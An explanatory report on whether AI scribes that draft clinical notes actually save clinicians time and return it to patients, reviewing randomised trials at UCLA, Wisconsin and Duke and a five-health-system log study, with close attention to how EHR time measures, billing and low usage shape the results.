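# Does automating clinical documentation return time to patient care?

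## What an AI scribe does and where a saved minute can go

An AI scribe is software that records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note for the patient's medical record. Vendors and researchers also call it ambient AI or ambient documentation, because it runs in the background while clinician and patient talk. American hospitals use products including Abridge, Nuance DAX Copilot and Ambience. In February 2026 Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health record (EHR) systems, released its own scribe, which Healthcare Dive reported can also suggest orders based on the conversation.

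Hospitals buy AI scribes largely to save clinicians time, and vendors also say that patients will benefit from the time saved. The software may shorten note-writing without giving patients any of that time, because the clinic books more appointments or the clinician goes home earlier. Whether a study tests the time savings or the benefit to patients depends on what its researchers measured.

### One visit through the software

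Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, describe how Abridge works at a large American academic health network. In one example, a patient comes in with shortness of breath and chest tightness. The physician starts a recording, usually on a phone, and conducts the visit as normal.

A speech recognition program turns the audio into a verbatim transcript. On Abridge's internal benchmark of medical conversations, it makes about one error for every eight words but catches 97% of the medical terms. A second program, built on large language models, then writes the note using the transcript, earlier visit notes, and the diagnoses already in the patient's record. It reorganizes the conversation into the standard parts of a clinical note: the history of the present illness, the physical examination, and the assessment and plan.

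Another model compares the draft with the transcript and flags claims the conversation does not support. It grades each one by how well the transcript supports it and how much harm it could do if left in. The system then rewords the claim, deletes it, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. Some errors still get through. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) lists inventions, omissions, misread context and statements credited to the wrong speaker. It also notes that the software works from sound alone. A swollen ankle or a frightened expression does not reach the transcript unless somebody mentions it.

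The physician then opens the draft note next to the transcript. Highlighting a passage of the note shows the lines of conversation behind it. The physician can edit the note but not the transcript. Once signed, the note enters the medical record and the physician is responsible for it. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps the audio and transcript for 30 days, after which nobody can check the signed note against the conversation.

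Abridge comes in two forms, and the difference matters for measuring time. One runs inside Epic, so the physician records, reviews and signs without leaving the EHR. The other is a separate application, in which the physician reviews the draft on Abridge's web page and then sends the finished text to the patient's chart.

### Note-writing before AI scribes

AI scribes are meant to relieve a documentation burden usually put at 2.3 hours for every 8 hours of patient care. The figure comes from *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024), which analysed activity logs from November 2021 to April 2022 for 200,081 US physicians at 396 organisations that used Epic. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) opens by citing it.

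These physicians actively worked in the EHR for 5.8 hours per 8 hours of booked appointments. Documentation took the most time, at 2.3 hours. They spent another 1.1 hours reviewing charts and about 0.8 hours each on orders, inbox messages and everything else. Only 3.4 of the 5.8 hours fell within clinic hours, while 1.2 came before or after clinic and 1.3 on days with no appointments. EHR time varied widely by specialty, from 2.5 hours in anaesthesiology to 7.3 in primary care and 8.4 in infectious disease. An AI scribe directly affects the 2.3 hours of documentation and affects the other 3.5 hours only indirectly, if at all.

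Clinicians had ways to reduce this work before language models. Some dictated to speech recognition software, which saved typing, but they still had to compose and correct the note. Topaz and colleagues put the error rate of such systems at 7 to 11%. Others worked with a human scribe, who wrote up the visit as it happened. Topaz and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which human scribes were more than four times as likely as physicians writing their own notes to produce notes that physicians rated accurate. A human scribe in the room can also see the patient, and over time learns how a particular doctor likes notes written. Rotenstein and colleagues accept that human scribes can reduce EHR time, but say that cost and the supply of workers kept them from spreading further. Hospitals see AI scribes as a way to get the same service without the staffing problem.

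### How many clinicians use one

US hospitals adopted AI scribes quickly. In a survey of 2,203 hospitals that ran from April to October 2025, 73% reported using ambient documentation, more than reported any other use of AI (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that, among hospitals on Epic, larger, not-for-profit and financially stronger ones were more likely to have it. These figures count a hospital where ten doctors use the tool the same as one where every doctor does.

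Surveys of physicians give much lower numbers. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), run in January and February, 28% of physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. In a survey that Doximity, an online network for physicians, finished the same winter, 29% used voice-based documentation or ambient scribes (HIT Consultant, 2026). Both categories include more than AI scribes, so probably no more than a little under 30% of physicians used them at the start of 2026. Use has very likely risen since. In November 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported a newer Doximity survey in which more than half of physicians used AI every day, but that figure covers every kind of AI, including literature searches.

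Clinicians who have a scribe also don't always use it. At the network in Aslim and colleagues' study, 56% of eligible physicians produced a first AI-drafted note within a month, and nearly all had done so within fourteen months, but a single note doesn't show regular use. Of the 1,809 clinicians with access in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, 577 used the scribe for at least half of their visits and 780 used it for fewer; the vendors could not supply the figure for the remaining 452. Because use varies, many researchers use an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone who got the tool, whether or not they used it. This gives a fair picture of what a hospital gets for its money but understates what the software does for a person who relies on it.

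### How researchers measure the time

Most time measurements come from the EHR itself. Epic's reporting platform, Signal, logs what each user does and when. Its clock runs while the user types or moves the mouse and stops after five seconds without either. Signal assigns the time to whichever function the user has open, such as notes, orders or the inbox. Researchers take three main measures from the log. Time in notes, or documentation time, is the minutes spent writing, editing or reviewing notes. Total EHR time covers everything in the system. Work outside work is EHR time outside scheduled hours or on unscheduled days. Signal counts scheduled hours from 30 minutes before the first appointment to 30 minutes after the last.

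Each of these measures can be inaccurate. The clock stops after five seconds if a physician reads a long draft without touching the mouse. The EHR log also misses time spent reviewing drafts on a vendor's separate web page, which can make the saving look bigger than it is. The 30-minute margins hide some late finishes. Holmgren and colleagues note that their scheduling data do not show time an employer has set aside for EHR work, so a physician catching up during a paid administrative afternoon can look the same as one working at home. An alternative measure, "pajama time", counts EHR work done during fixed hours. *Association Between Electronic Health Record Time and Quality of Care Metrics* defines these as 5:30 pm to 7:00 am plus weekends. That suits a physician with ordinary office hours, but it counts a scheduled evening clinic as after-hours work.

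Researchers divide minutes by the amount of clinical work, because raw totals would mostly reflect who works full time. They most often report minutes per eight scheduled patient hours. A physician with 20 booked hours a week who spends 5.75 hours on notes and one with 32 booked hours who spends 9.2 both average 2.3 hours on notes per eight booked hours. Other researchers divide by the number of appointments. *The Impact of Telemedicine on Physicians' After-hours Electronic Health Record*, for example, reports work outside work per appointment.

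Measuring time in notes per visit can give a different answer from measuring it per eight scheduled hours. Suppose a physician sees 16 patients in eight booked hours and spends 138 minutes on their notes, or 8.6 minutes a visit. With an AI scribe, the notes take 8 minutes each, and the clinic adds two patients to the same eight hours. Time in notes falls by 7% per visit but rises from 138 to 144 minutes per eight scheduled hours, so the physician is no freer than before. Counting visits causes another problem in teams with nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Comparison of Work Patterns Between Physicians and Advanced Practice Practitioners* explains that Signal counts their visits only when they see patients independently but counts their EHR time in every case.

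### How billing turns visits into numbers

US clinicians bill an office visit at a level from 1 to 5, with higher levels for more complex visits. Each level carries a number of work relative value units (wRVUs), the standard US measure of billed physician work. According to Aslim and colleagues, a level 3 visit of roughly 15 minutes earns 1.30 wRVUs, and a level 5 visit of roughly 45 minutes earns 2.80. Many physicians have a contractual bonus that depends largely on their wRVUs, so wRVUs matter to them as well as to their employer.

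A physician's wRVUs can rise because they see more patients or because they bill visits at higher levels. Ten level 3 visits earn 13.0 wRVUs. Seeing two more level 3 patients brings the total to 15.6, while seeing the same ten patients and billing two of them at level 5 brings it to 16.0. Throughput, the number of patients seen in a given period, rises only in the first case. The higher billing in the second could reflect sicker patients, fuller notes that justify a level the physician had been too busy to document, or billing that has come to exceed the care provided. Total wRVUs can't distinguish between any of these explanations.

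### The places a saved minute can go

PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), a report from an institute that assesses health technology, lists the gains that drew health systems to AI scribes: less documentation during and after work, capacity for more visits, or more revenue per visit. It does not list more time with the same patient, which is probably what most patients would take "time back for patient care" to mean.

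A saved minute is hardest to detect when it goes to attention during the visit. Clinicians do a lot of typing while the patient is talking. If the software takes over that typing, the EHR log shows fewer minutes in notes, but the visit may last just as long. The clinician may look at the patient instead of the screen, which the log does not record. Detecting this change takes an observer in the room or a video recording to time gaze, talk and the length of the visit. Surveys can add whether patients felt they had the doctor's attention, which is related but not identical.

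Clinicians can also spend the saved time on other work for patients, such as answering messages, following up test results or reading records before a visit. EHR logs are good at detecting this because they break time down by function. If time in notes falls but total EHR time falls less or not at all, some of the saved time may have moved to other EHR tasks. That gap alone doesn't show which tasks, and the logs don't record work outside the EHR, such as a phone call to a relative.

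Some of the time saved goes to checking the draft for errors, which clinicians have a professional and legal duty to do. When they review the draft inside the EHR, time in notes already includes much of that review, so the measured saving is closer to the net saving. When the scribe runs as a separate application, review time would show up only in direct observation or the vendor's usage data.

If the clinic fills the time with extra appointments, visit counts and billing records will show the change, without observers or surveys. Whether this counts as returning time to patient care depends on the definition. Aslim and colleagues treat added appointments as time moved toward direct patient care. That is a fair description for someone on a waiting list, since a visit next week is worth more than a longer one in three months. But the patient already in the room gains nothing, and may get less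 time if the schedule is fuller.

The clinician may instead go home earlier, or stop writing notes after the children are in bed. Work outside work measures this, with the weaknesses described above. Surveys of clinicians can show what the log misses, such as whether the evenings feel different, but they rely on memory and on the opinions of people who may like the tool. An earlier evening is a real benefit to clinicians, but it may help patients only indirectly, by helping to keep doctors in their jobs.

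Randomised trials can use any of the measures in this list. Assigning the scribe at random makes it possible to attribute a change to the software. Without random assignment, the keenest or most overworked clinicians might have signed up first. But a trial can find time only in the activities that its log, observer, billing file or questionnaire covers.

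## Randomised trials: how much note-writing time was saved

Researchers have run only a few randomised trials of AI scribes, mainly measuring time spent on notes. The two main trials appeared in *NEJM AI* in November 2025. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one product cut time spent on notes by 9.5% and another made no clear difference. At the University of Wisconsin, a third product cut it by about 22 minutes a day. Much of the difference between the two trials probably comes from how often clinicians used the software.

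### Why random assignment matters

Without random assignment, clinicians choose whether to take up a scribe, and they also choose which visits to use it for.

Preiksaitis and colleagues studied an academic emergency department where physicians chose when to use the AI scribe DAX Copilot. According to the scoping review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, physicians used it in 976 of 8,740 eligible visits, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of those 976. They used it more often for less urgent patients and for visits that needed no interpreter. Documentation during the shift took 2 minutes 45 seconds with the scribe and 3 minutes 50 seconds without it, a difference of 28%. Some of that difference probably comes from simpler visits, which need shorter notes anyway, and some from the habits of the few physicians who used the scribe most. The comparison does not isolate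 the software's effect.

Random assignment avoids this bias if the groups are large enough, but the participants may still differ from other clinicians. The trials below randomly assigned the tool among volunteers and others who agreed to take part, so their results apply best to clinicians who want a scribe, and less well to a hospital that gives one to everybody.

### UCLA: two products against usual care

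Paul Lukac and colleagues describe the UCLA trial in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). According to the preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, they recruited 313 outpatient physicians through department leaders and emails, and 238 qualified. The physicians came from 14 specialties. A third got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third got a rival product, Nabla, and a third carried on as before. The trial ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025.

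With only about 80 physicians in each group, simple randomisation could have put too many slow note-writers in one group. The researchers therefore used covariate-constrained randomisation, choosing at random among only those allocations that balanced the groups on time in notes, burnout and clinic days per week.

The main outcome was the change in the logarithm of time in notes. A few physicians spend far longer on notes than the rest and can dominate a plain average. On a logarithmic scale, a drop from 10 minutes to 9 counts the same as a drop from 4 minutes to 3.6, so the results can be expressed as percentages.

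Time in notes fell 9.5% further among physicians with Nabla than among those without a scribe. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 1.8% to 17.2%. With DAX it fell 1.7% further, with an interval from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise, so the result fits both no effect and a saving about as large as Nabla's. In a direct comparison, Nabla came out 7.8% ahead, but the interval began at 0.1%, which is weak evidence for preferring one product to the other.

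The saving per note looks small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that average time per note fell by 41 seconds for physicians using Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds before the trial to 3 minutes 49 seconds during it. Physicians without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. The difference is 23 seconds per note, or about six minutes over a day of 16 visits.

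It is unclear why the control group sped up. Visits may have been simpler around the holidays, or physicians may write faster when they know they are being timed. Comparing only Nabla users before and after they started using the software would have suggested that it saved 41 seconds, nearly twice the trial's estimate.

#### What low use does to the result

Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%. Lukac and colleagues analysed the results by intention to treat, so most of the notes in the Nabla average were written without Nabla.

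If having the tool made no difference to the 70% of notes that physicians wrote without it, the whole average saving of 23 seconds came from the other 29.5%. That is a saving of roughly 78 seconds per note written with the tool (23 ÷ 0.295), or close to 30% of the time a note took before the trial.

The 78 seconds is not a reliable estimate of what a physician would save by using Nabla at every visit, because physicians chose when to turn it on and may have picked the visits where it helped most. Dividing the ends of the confidence interval by the same 0.295 also widens it, to a range of 6% to 58%.

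Low use cannot explain the weaker result for DAX, because physicians used it slightly more often than Nabla. The same calculation for DAX gives a saving of only about 5% per scribed note. Patient refusal explains little of the low use, since fewer than 10% of patients declined. In most of the other unscribed visits, either the physician preferred not to use the scribe or something about the visit or the set-up made it impractical.

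#### Relief without a measured saving

Physicians' scores on the Mini-Z, a questionnaire on burnout and working conditions scored from 10 to 50, improved by 2.83 points with DAX and 2.69 with Nabla, relative to the control group. The DAX group's scores improved even though their time in notes had barely changed.

The reported relief has at least two possible explanations. Editing a draft may be less tiring than composing a note from memory, even if it takes as long. Physicians also knew whether they had received the tool, and people who receive something they signed up for may give more favourable answers. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because physicians will always know whether software is writing their notes. Under either explanation, reported relief is a poor guide to minutes saved.

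### Wisconsin: one product in three waves

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, tested Abridge with 66 practitioners: 48 physicians, 13 physician assistants and 5 nurse practitioners. Nearly half worked in family medicine. They used Abridge through Epic, so the log could count the time they spent checking drafts there.

The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone starts without the tool and groups receive it one after another, in random order, until everyone has it. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* that UW Health could not equip all the practitioners at once and wanted to guarantee each of them access. A copy of the trial's registry entry, Syfrah's *NCT06517082* (2024), gives the schedule.

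| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | usual notes | AI scribe | AI scribe | AI scribe |
| Group 2 | usual notes | usual notes | AI scribe | AI scribe |
| Group 3 | usual notes | usual notes | usual notes | AI scribe |

In weeks 7 to 12, the researchers can compare group 1 with the two groups still waiting. In weeks 13 to 18, they can compare groups 1 and 2 with group 3. They can also compare each practitioner before and after the switch. The statistical model adjusts for changes that affect everyone in a given period, such as a winter rush, so that these are not mistaken for effects of the software. The design is weaker in the final six weeks, when everyone has the scribe and there is no untreated group to help the researchers tell whether the saving grew or shrank.

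#### How UW Health got clinicians to use it

Practitioners qualified only if they saw at least 20 patients a week, owned an Apple mobile device, completed training and were willing to use the software. Anyone already using a scribe had to stop. Before the trial, UW Health tested the set-up with 20 practitioners for three and a half months, revising the training and note templates as problems came up. It also set a minimum acceptable usage rate of 48% and considered this when allocating licences.

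*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, January 2026) reports that the typical practitioner in the trial used the scribe for 71% of notes. That is more than twice the rate at UCLA, although Wisconsin's figure is a median across practitioners and UCLA's is a share of all visits. Afshar credits the preparation for the high rate, according to NIH Collaboratory's *New Podcast Episode Considers Impact of New Digital Technologies* (2026). The entry rules must have helped too, since they kept out people who did not want the tool.

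Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives a lower figure, 38% of the 71,487 notes that practitioners wrote during the trial. The two numbers are compatible because the 71,487 notes include those written before each group had the scribe.

#### Time saved, and the trouble with outliers

Practitioners using the scribe spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on notes, with a confidence interval of 10 to 33 minutes. If they started near the national average of 2.3 hours of note-writing per eight hours of patient care, the scribe saved them roughly a sixth of that time.

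The time saved in Wisconsin looks much larger than UCLA's six minutes, but heavier use of the scribe could account for much of the difference. If a scribed note saved 78 seconds, as in the rough calculation for Nabla, a clinician who used the scribe for 71% of 16 daily visits would save about 15 minutes a day, which falls within the Wisconsin interval. The rest of the difference could come from the training, the product, the kind of practitioner who joined, or chance.

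Work outside work, the other time measure, fell by 0.50 hours a day (interval 0.09 to 0.90), but this result was less reliable. The researchers later found extreme values that their own processing had created. They had scaled each day's EHR time to an eight-hour workday, which can inflate short days. For example, a practitioner who held a one-hour clinic and spent 45 minutes on notes afterwards would be recorded as spending six hours.

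When the researchers dropped the highest 3% of daily values, the fall in work outside work shrank to 0.19 hours (about 11 minutes) and was no longer statistically significant. When they dropped the top 0.5% of values for time in notes, the saving fell only from 0.36 to 0.34 hours and the interval narrowed. The reduction in note-writing time therefore looks solid, but the half-hour fall in work outside work may be mostly an artefact of extreme values.

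Public accounts of the trial sometimes confuse time in notes with work outside work. UW Health's press release *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* credits the scribe with cutting documentation time by 30 minutes a day. But the trial found a 22-minute fall in time in notes, and the 30 minutes is the fall in work outside work before the researchers removed the outliers. Adding the two figures would also be wrong, because time spent writing notes at home counts towards both.

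#### Burnout and fulfilment

Both time measures were secondary outcomes. The researchers sized the trial to detect changes in well-being, measured with the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index, a questionnaire UW Health already gave its staff. Burnout, which on this index combines work exhaustion and detachment from other people, fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.62.

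Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, with a p-value of 0.04 and a confidence interval, 0.004 to 0.28, that just excludes zero. The researchers did not count this as significant because they had two main outcomes and split the usual 5% allowance for false positives between them, so each needed a p-value below 0.025. As at UCLA, practitioners knew when they had the scribe, which could have influenced their answers.

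#### Checks on notes and diagnosis codes

A scribe that saves time by producing worse notes shifts work to whoever reads them next, so Afshar and Baumann's team used a language model to rate 7,966 randomly sampled notes on a nine-item quality scale. The notes averaged 4.44 out of five for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 3.97 for how well they drew information together. Twelve notes contained stigmatising language.

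These are good scores, but Afshar and Baumann gave no matching scores for notes that practitioners had written themselves. The scores alone therefore don't support Consultant360's summary that documentation time fell "without loss of note quality". Individual notes could also contain serious errors despite the average accuracy score of 4.44.

The researchers did have a comparison for diagnosis codes. US clinicians must attach codes from a standard list, ICD-10, to each bill, and the note must support them. Professional coders reviewed 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe, and scored from 0 to 10 how well the diagnoses in each note matched those on the bill. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 and the others 5.94.

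An episode from the preparation phase suggests that this result depends on more than the scribe. The old note template automatically listed every diagnosis the practitioner entered during the visit. When UW Health introduced the scribe, it simplified the template and left out the list. Afshar and colleagues report that coding accuracy dropped from 79% to 35%, then returned to 80% after UW Health restored the list and retrained the practitioners. The software's model of the conversation had not caused the drop. A hospital that bought the same product without checking its templates could have ended up with worse records than before.

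#### When the scribe replaces a person

After the trial, UW Health extended Abridge to hundreds more clinicians, and it reports that about 800 now use the tool. Over the same period it cut the number of practitioners with a virtual scribe (a person who follows the visit remotely and writes the note) from 250 to 35, which lowered costs by $4.4 million. UW Health planned to cut $2 million from its budget because of these savings.

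Practitioners who already have a human scribe may save no time with the software, and could lose some, because it replaces the scribe's work rather than their own typing. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Morey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in one emergency department where physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section per adult patient with Abridge and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. In the Wisconsin trial, 12 of the 66 practitioners had used scribes before it began. If they followed the same pattern, the average saving of 22 minutes understates how much time the software saved those who had been writing their own notes.

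### Smaller trials and comparisons between products

The third trial against usual care is much smaller. In *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), researchers assigned 25 volunteer clinicians in community primary care and urgent care to DAX Copilot and 20 to their usual methods, for three months. Twelve of the 25 used the scribe in fewer than 45% of visits, and only seven used it in 70% or more.

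The researchers sorted clinicians into these groups after the fact and reported the largest changes among the seven heaviest users. In visits for a specific problem, those clinicians spent 1.4 minutes less on each note than before, and their notes were 35% shorter. The p-value for both changes was 0.38, which means that changes at least this large would occur more than a third of the time if the scribe had no effect. The grouping also loses the benefit of randomisation, because clinicians were randomly assigned to receive DAX but chose how much to use it, and those who stick with a tool are often those it suits. The researchers conclude that DAX "can improve documentation efficiency", but they studied too few clinicians to show that it did.

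Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues at Duke University (2026) compared two AI scribes, identified only as A and B, in a crossover trial titled *Comparing ambient scribes*. They randomly divided 160 volunteer clinicians into two groups of 80. Each group used one scribe and then switched to the other, so the researchers could compare the products within the same person.

Clinicians spent 3.19 fewer minutes a day in notes with product B than with product A (interval 1.50 to 4.87 minutes), and B scored higher for satisfaction. The products did not differ meaningfully in "pajama time", the measure of evening and weekend EHR work, which the researchers describe as largely unaffected overall. They suggest that the choice of participants and the timing of the study may explain this.

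Every clinician in this trial had a scribe, so the trial gives a sense of how much the choice of vendor matters but cannot show how much time either product saves compared with no scribe. The difference of three minutes a day between the products is real, but small compared with the gap between clinicians who use a scribe for most visits and those who use it for a third.

Ratings of competing products also need careful interpretation. Webb, Chu and Turer compared DAX and Abridge over six weeks in an emergency department, where 18 of 20 enrolled clinicians completed both phases. DAX had higher satisfaction scores before adjustment, but the preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for which tool each clinician had tried first. They measured perceived burden, not time spent on notes, and call for larger studies with objective outcomes.

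### What the trials did not measure

None of these trials timed how long clinicians spent with patients, or how much of a visit they spent looking at the patient. UCLA researchers later used their trial's data to study patient experience, and the Wisconsin team interviewed patients and practitioners, but neither team timed the visits in this follow-up work.

The trials also provide little evidence about where the saved minutes went. In the Wisconsin trial, time in notes fell by about 20 minutes a day after the researchers trimmed the outliers, and work outside work fell by about 11 minutes. The interval for the second figure runs from no change to a 23-minute reduction, and the two measures overlap, so these results don't establish that half the saving went to shorter evenings and half to the working day.

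The trials also did not measure health outcomes. The Wisconsin researchers' closest measure was a count of patient follow-up within two weeks, which records contact with the clinic, not whether anyone got better. UCLA Health acknowledges this gap and calls for longer studies at several institutions that would cover the quality, cost and experience of care. The trial sites were also few and small. Three of the trials took place in academic health systems, and a rural practice without a team to train its staff may not reach the 71% use seen in Wisconsin.

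Participants used a scribe for at most 18 weeks in the Wisconsin trial and two months in the UCLA trial. UCLA had scheduled its trial ahead of a system-wide roll-out of whichever tool it selected, according to MedPath's copy of the registry entry, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*. Eight weeks is long enough to learn a new tool but probably too short for a clinic to reorganise around it. Managers may eventually lengthen clinics or shorten appointments if they see that notes take less time, but schedules often fill weeks or months ahead, so a short trial could end before clinicians see any extra patients.

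The software has also changed since then. Afshar and Baumann note that the vendor controls the product and can update it without notice, so a clinician may be using a different version of the scribe in week 15 than in week 2. Their team checked for sudden shifts every two weeks and found no drift during the trial. Both main trials had finished by the end of March 2025, so their estimates apply to the products clinicians were using that winter.

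## Record-system logs from large deployments

The randomised trials followed a few hundred clinicians for a few months. Hospitals have meanwhile given AI scribes to thousands, and the EHR routinely logs what each of them does. Researchers can use those logs to study far more clinicians in ordinary working conditions. But hospitals did not assign the scribes at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them.

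### Comparing changes instead of levels

Rotenstein and colleagues published the main study of this kind in JAMA in April 2026. They pooled logs from five academic health systems that introduced AI scribes between June 2023 and August 2025: Mass General Brigham, Emory, Yale New Haven, and the University of California's systems in San Francisco and Davis. Of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 received access to a scribe, and the study counted all 1,809 as adopters, even those who never used it. Clinicians opted in at four of the five sites, so the adopters were mostly volunteers.

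Comparing adopters' documentation time before and after probably understates the saving. Their time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per eight scheduled patient hours, or about 7 minutes. Over the same period, documentation time rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours among clinicians without a scribe, and whatever made their notes take longer probably affected the adopters too.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the colleagues' change in documentation time from the adopters' change. If the adopters' time had changed by as much as their colleagues' did, it would have risen by 0.11 hours to 2.79. It fell to 2.57 instead, so the estimated saving is 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes. Comparing the two groups only at the end would have given 5 minutes, because the adopters spent more time on documentation to begin with.

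The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the scribe. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated the gap month by month for the year before adoption, and most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out other explanations. A physician might ask for a scribe during an unusually bad spell of paperwork that would have eased anyway, or cut back on clinic work in the same month.

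The researchers also repeated the analysis using only clinicians who got a scribe at some point, comparing those who already had one with those still waiting. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that the time saved merely reflects differences between clinicians who volunteer and those who don't.

### Sixteen minutes per eight scheduled hours

The published estimates come from a regression that refines the subtraction above. It compares each clinician with their own earlier months, which removes the effect of anything constant about that person, such as typing speed. It also adjusts for changes that affected everyone in a given month and, for the time measures, for the number of visits.

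| | Adopters, before → after | Non-adopters, before → after | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, hours | 2.68 → 2.57 | 2.55 → 2.66 | −16.0 minutes (−18.3 to −13.7) |
| Total EHR time, hours | 7.36 → 6.77 | 7.03 → 6.87 | −13.4 minutes (−17.7 to −9.1) |
| Work outside work, hours | 3.53 → 3.28 | 3.53 → 3.50 | −3.1 minutes (−6.8 to +0.5) |
| Visits per week | 28.2 → 26.8 | 26.3 → 24.5 | +0.49 visits (+0.17 to +0.81) |

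All times are per eight scheduled patient hours. The before and after columns are unadjusted and use a single starting date for each health system, the month its first clinician got a scribe. The regression uses each clinician's own starting date. Both approaches give similar savings in documentation time, but the saving in total EHR time is 26 minutes in the unadjusted figures and only 13.4 in the regression. The adjusted column is the better estimate of the effect, though the unadjusted columns are useful for seeing which way each group moved.

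The 16-minute saving is 10% of the time adopters had been spending on documentation, and the 13.4-minute saving is 3% of their total EHR time. Some accounts, including Shroff (2026) in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, wrongly give the saving as 16 minutes per encounter. At that rate, a clinician with 16 visits in eight hours would save 256 minutes, but adopters had been spending only 161 minutes on documentation.

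Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, describes the savings as daily, but that is accurate only for a day with eight booked hours. Many academic physicians split their week between clinic, teaching and research. If the adopters' 28 weekly visits took half an hour each, they had about 14 booked hours a week, and the scribe saved them roughly 28 minutes a week.

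Work outside work did not change significantly, but it did fall significantly when the researchers left out either Mass General Brigham or Davis, and when they used an alternative estimator designed for staggered roll-outs. The standard regression can compare later adopters with clinicians who already have the scribe, which distorts the result if the effect grows with time. The alternative avoids those comparisons. A small reduction in evening and weekend work is therefore possible, but the study does not establish one.

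Visits fell in both groups, by 1.47 a week among adopters and 1.83 among the others, so the "additional" half-visit a week mostly reflects a smaller decline among adopters. The typical adopter saw fewer patients than before, but about half a patient a week more than expected from the comparison.

The researchers estimated revenue by multiplying each clinician's visits at each billing level by the national Medicare rate for 2025. Adopters brought in $167 more a month (interval $87 to $248). None of the five systems required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest the extra revenue came from filling open slots, billing visits at higher levels, or both.

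### Which clinicians saved most

The averages combine groups with very different results. Times in the table below are adjusted changes in minutes per eight scheduled patient hours, and an asterisk marks a result whose confidence interval includes zero.

| Group | Documentation | Total EHR time | Work outside work | Visits per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | −26.9 | −25.0 | −3.4* | +0.18* |
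| Medical specialties | −12.5 | −9.9 | −2.6* | +0.67 |
| Surgical specialties | −7.0 | −2.8* | −5.1* | +0.37* |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −27.6 | −39.3 | −19.7 | +1.94 |
| Attending physicians | −13.3 | −8.2 | +0.2* | +0.24* |
| Women | −19.9 | −19.0 | −6.2 | +0.48 |
| Men | −10.8 | −5.9* | +0.8* | +0.51 |
| Scribe used in at least half of visits | −27.3 | −21.3 | −5.5* | +1.02 |
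| Scribe used less, or use unknown | −9.8 | −9.1 | −1.9* | +0.20* |

Adopters who spent more time on documentation to begin with tended to save more, because the software had more work to take over. Primary care adopters started at 3.02 hours of documentation per eight scheduled hours, compared with 2.08 for surgical adopters. Women started at 3.09 hours and men at 2.11.

Primary care clinicians saved twice as much documentation time as medical specialists but did not see significantly more patients. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants had nearly two more visits a week and were the only group in the table whose work outside work fell substantially. The number of minutes saved therefore doesn't predict how clinicians or their managers use the time.

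Resident physicians, who are still in specialist training, saved the most documentation time, 94 minutes. But only 37 residents had a scribe, and they had so few booked hours that scaling to eight scheduled hours inflates their figures, as it did for short clinic days in the Wisconsin trial. Before adoption, they averaged 14 hours in the EHR for every eight scheduled.

The 32% of adopters who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved nearly three times as much documentation time as the rest. They chose to use it heavily, so part of the gap may come from other differences between them and lighter users. But the 27 minutes they saved is close to the 22 minutes a day saved in the randomised Wisconsin trial, where use was also heavy. This is a good reason to think the scribe caused most of their saving.

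### Where the minutes may have gone

Documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes and total EHR time by 13.4. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work for patients, such as checking notes for accuracy, answering messages, following up test results or reviewing records. They did not measure this, which they list as a limitation of the study.

The logs are only weak evidence that time saved on documentation shifts to other EHR tasks. The 2.6-minute gap between the two figures is smaller than the uncertainty in either one. Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, total EHR time fell by more than documentation time did, the opposite of what such a shift would produce.

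A simpler reading is that clinicians spent most of the saved time away from the EHR. Only about 3 of the 13.4 minutes came from work outside scheduled hours, and that estimate is uncertain. The other ten or so came from EHR work during clinic hours. Some of that time may have gone to the extra half-visit a week, but the log does not record how clinicians used the rest.

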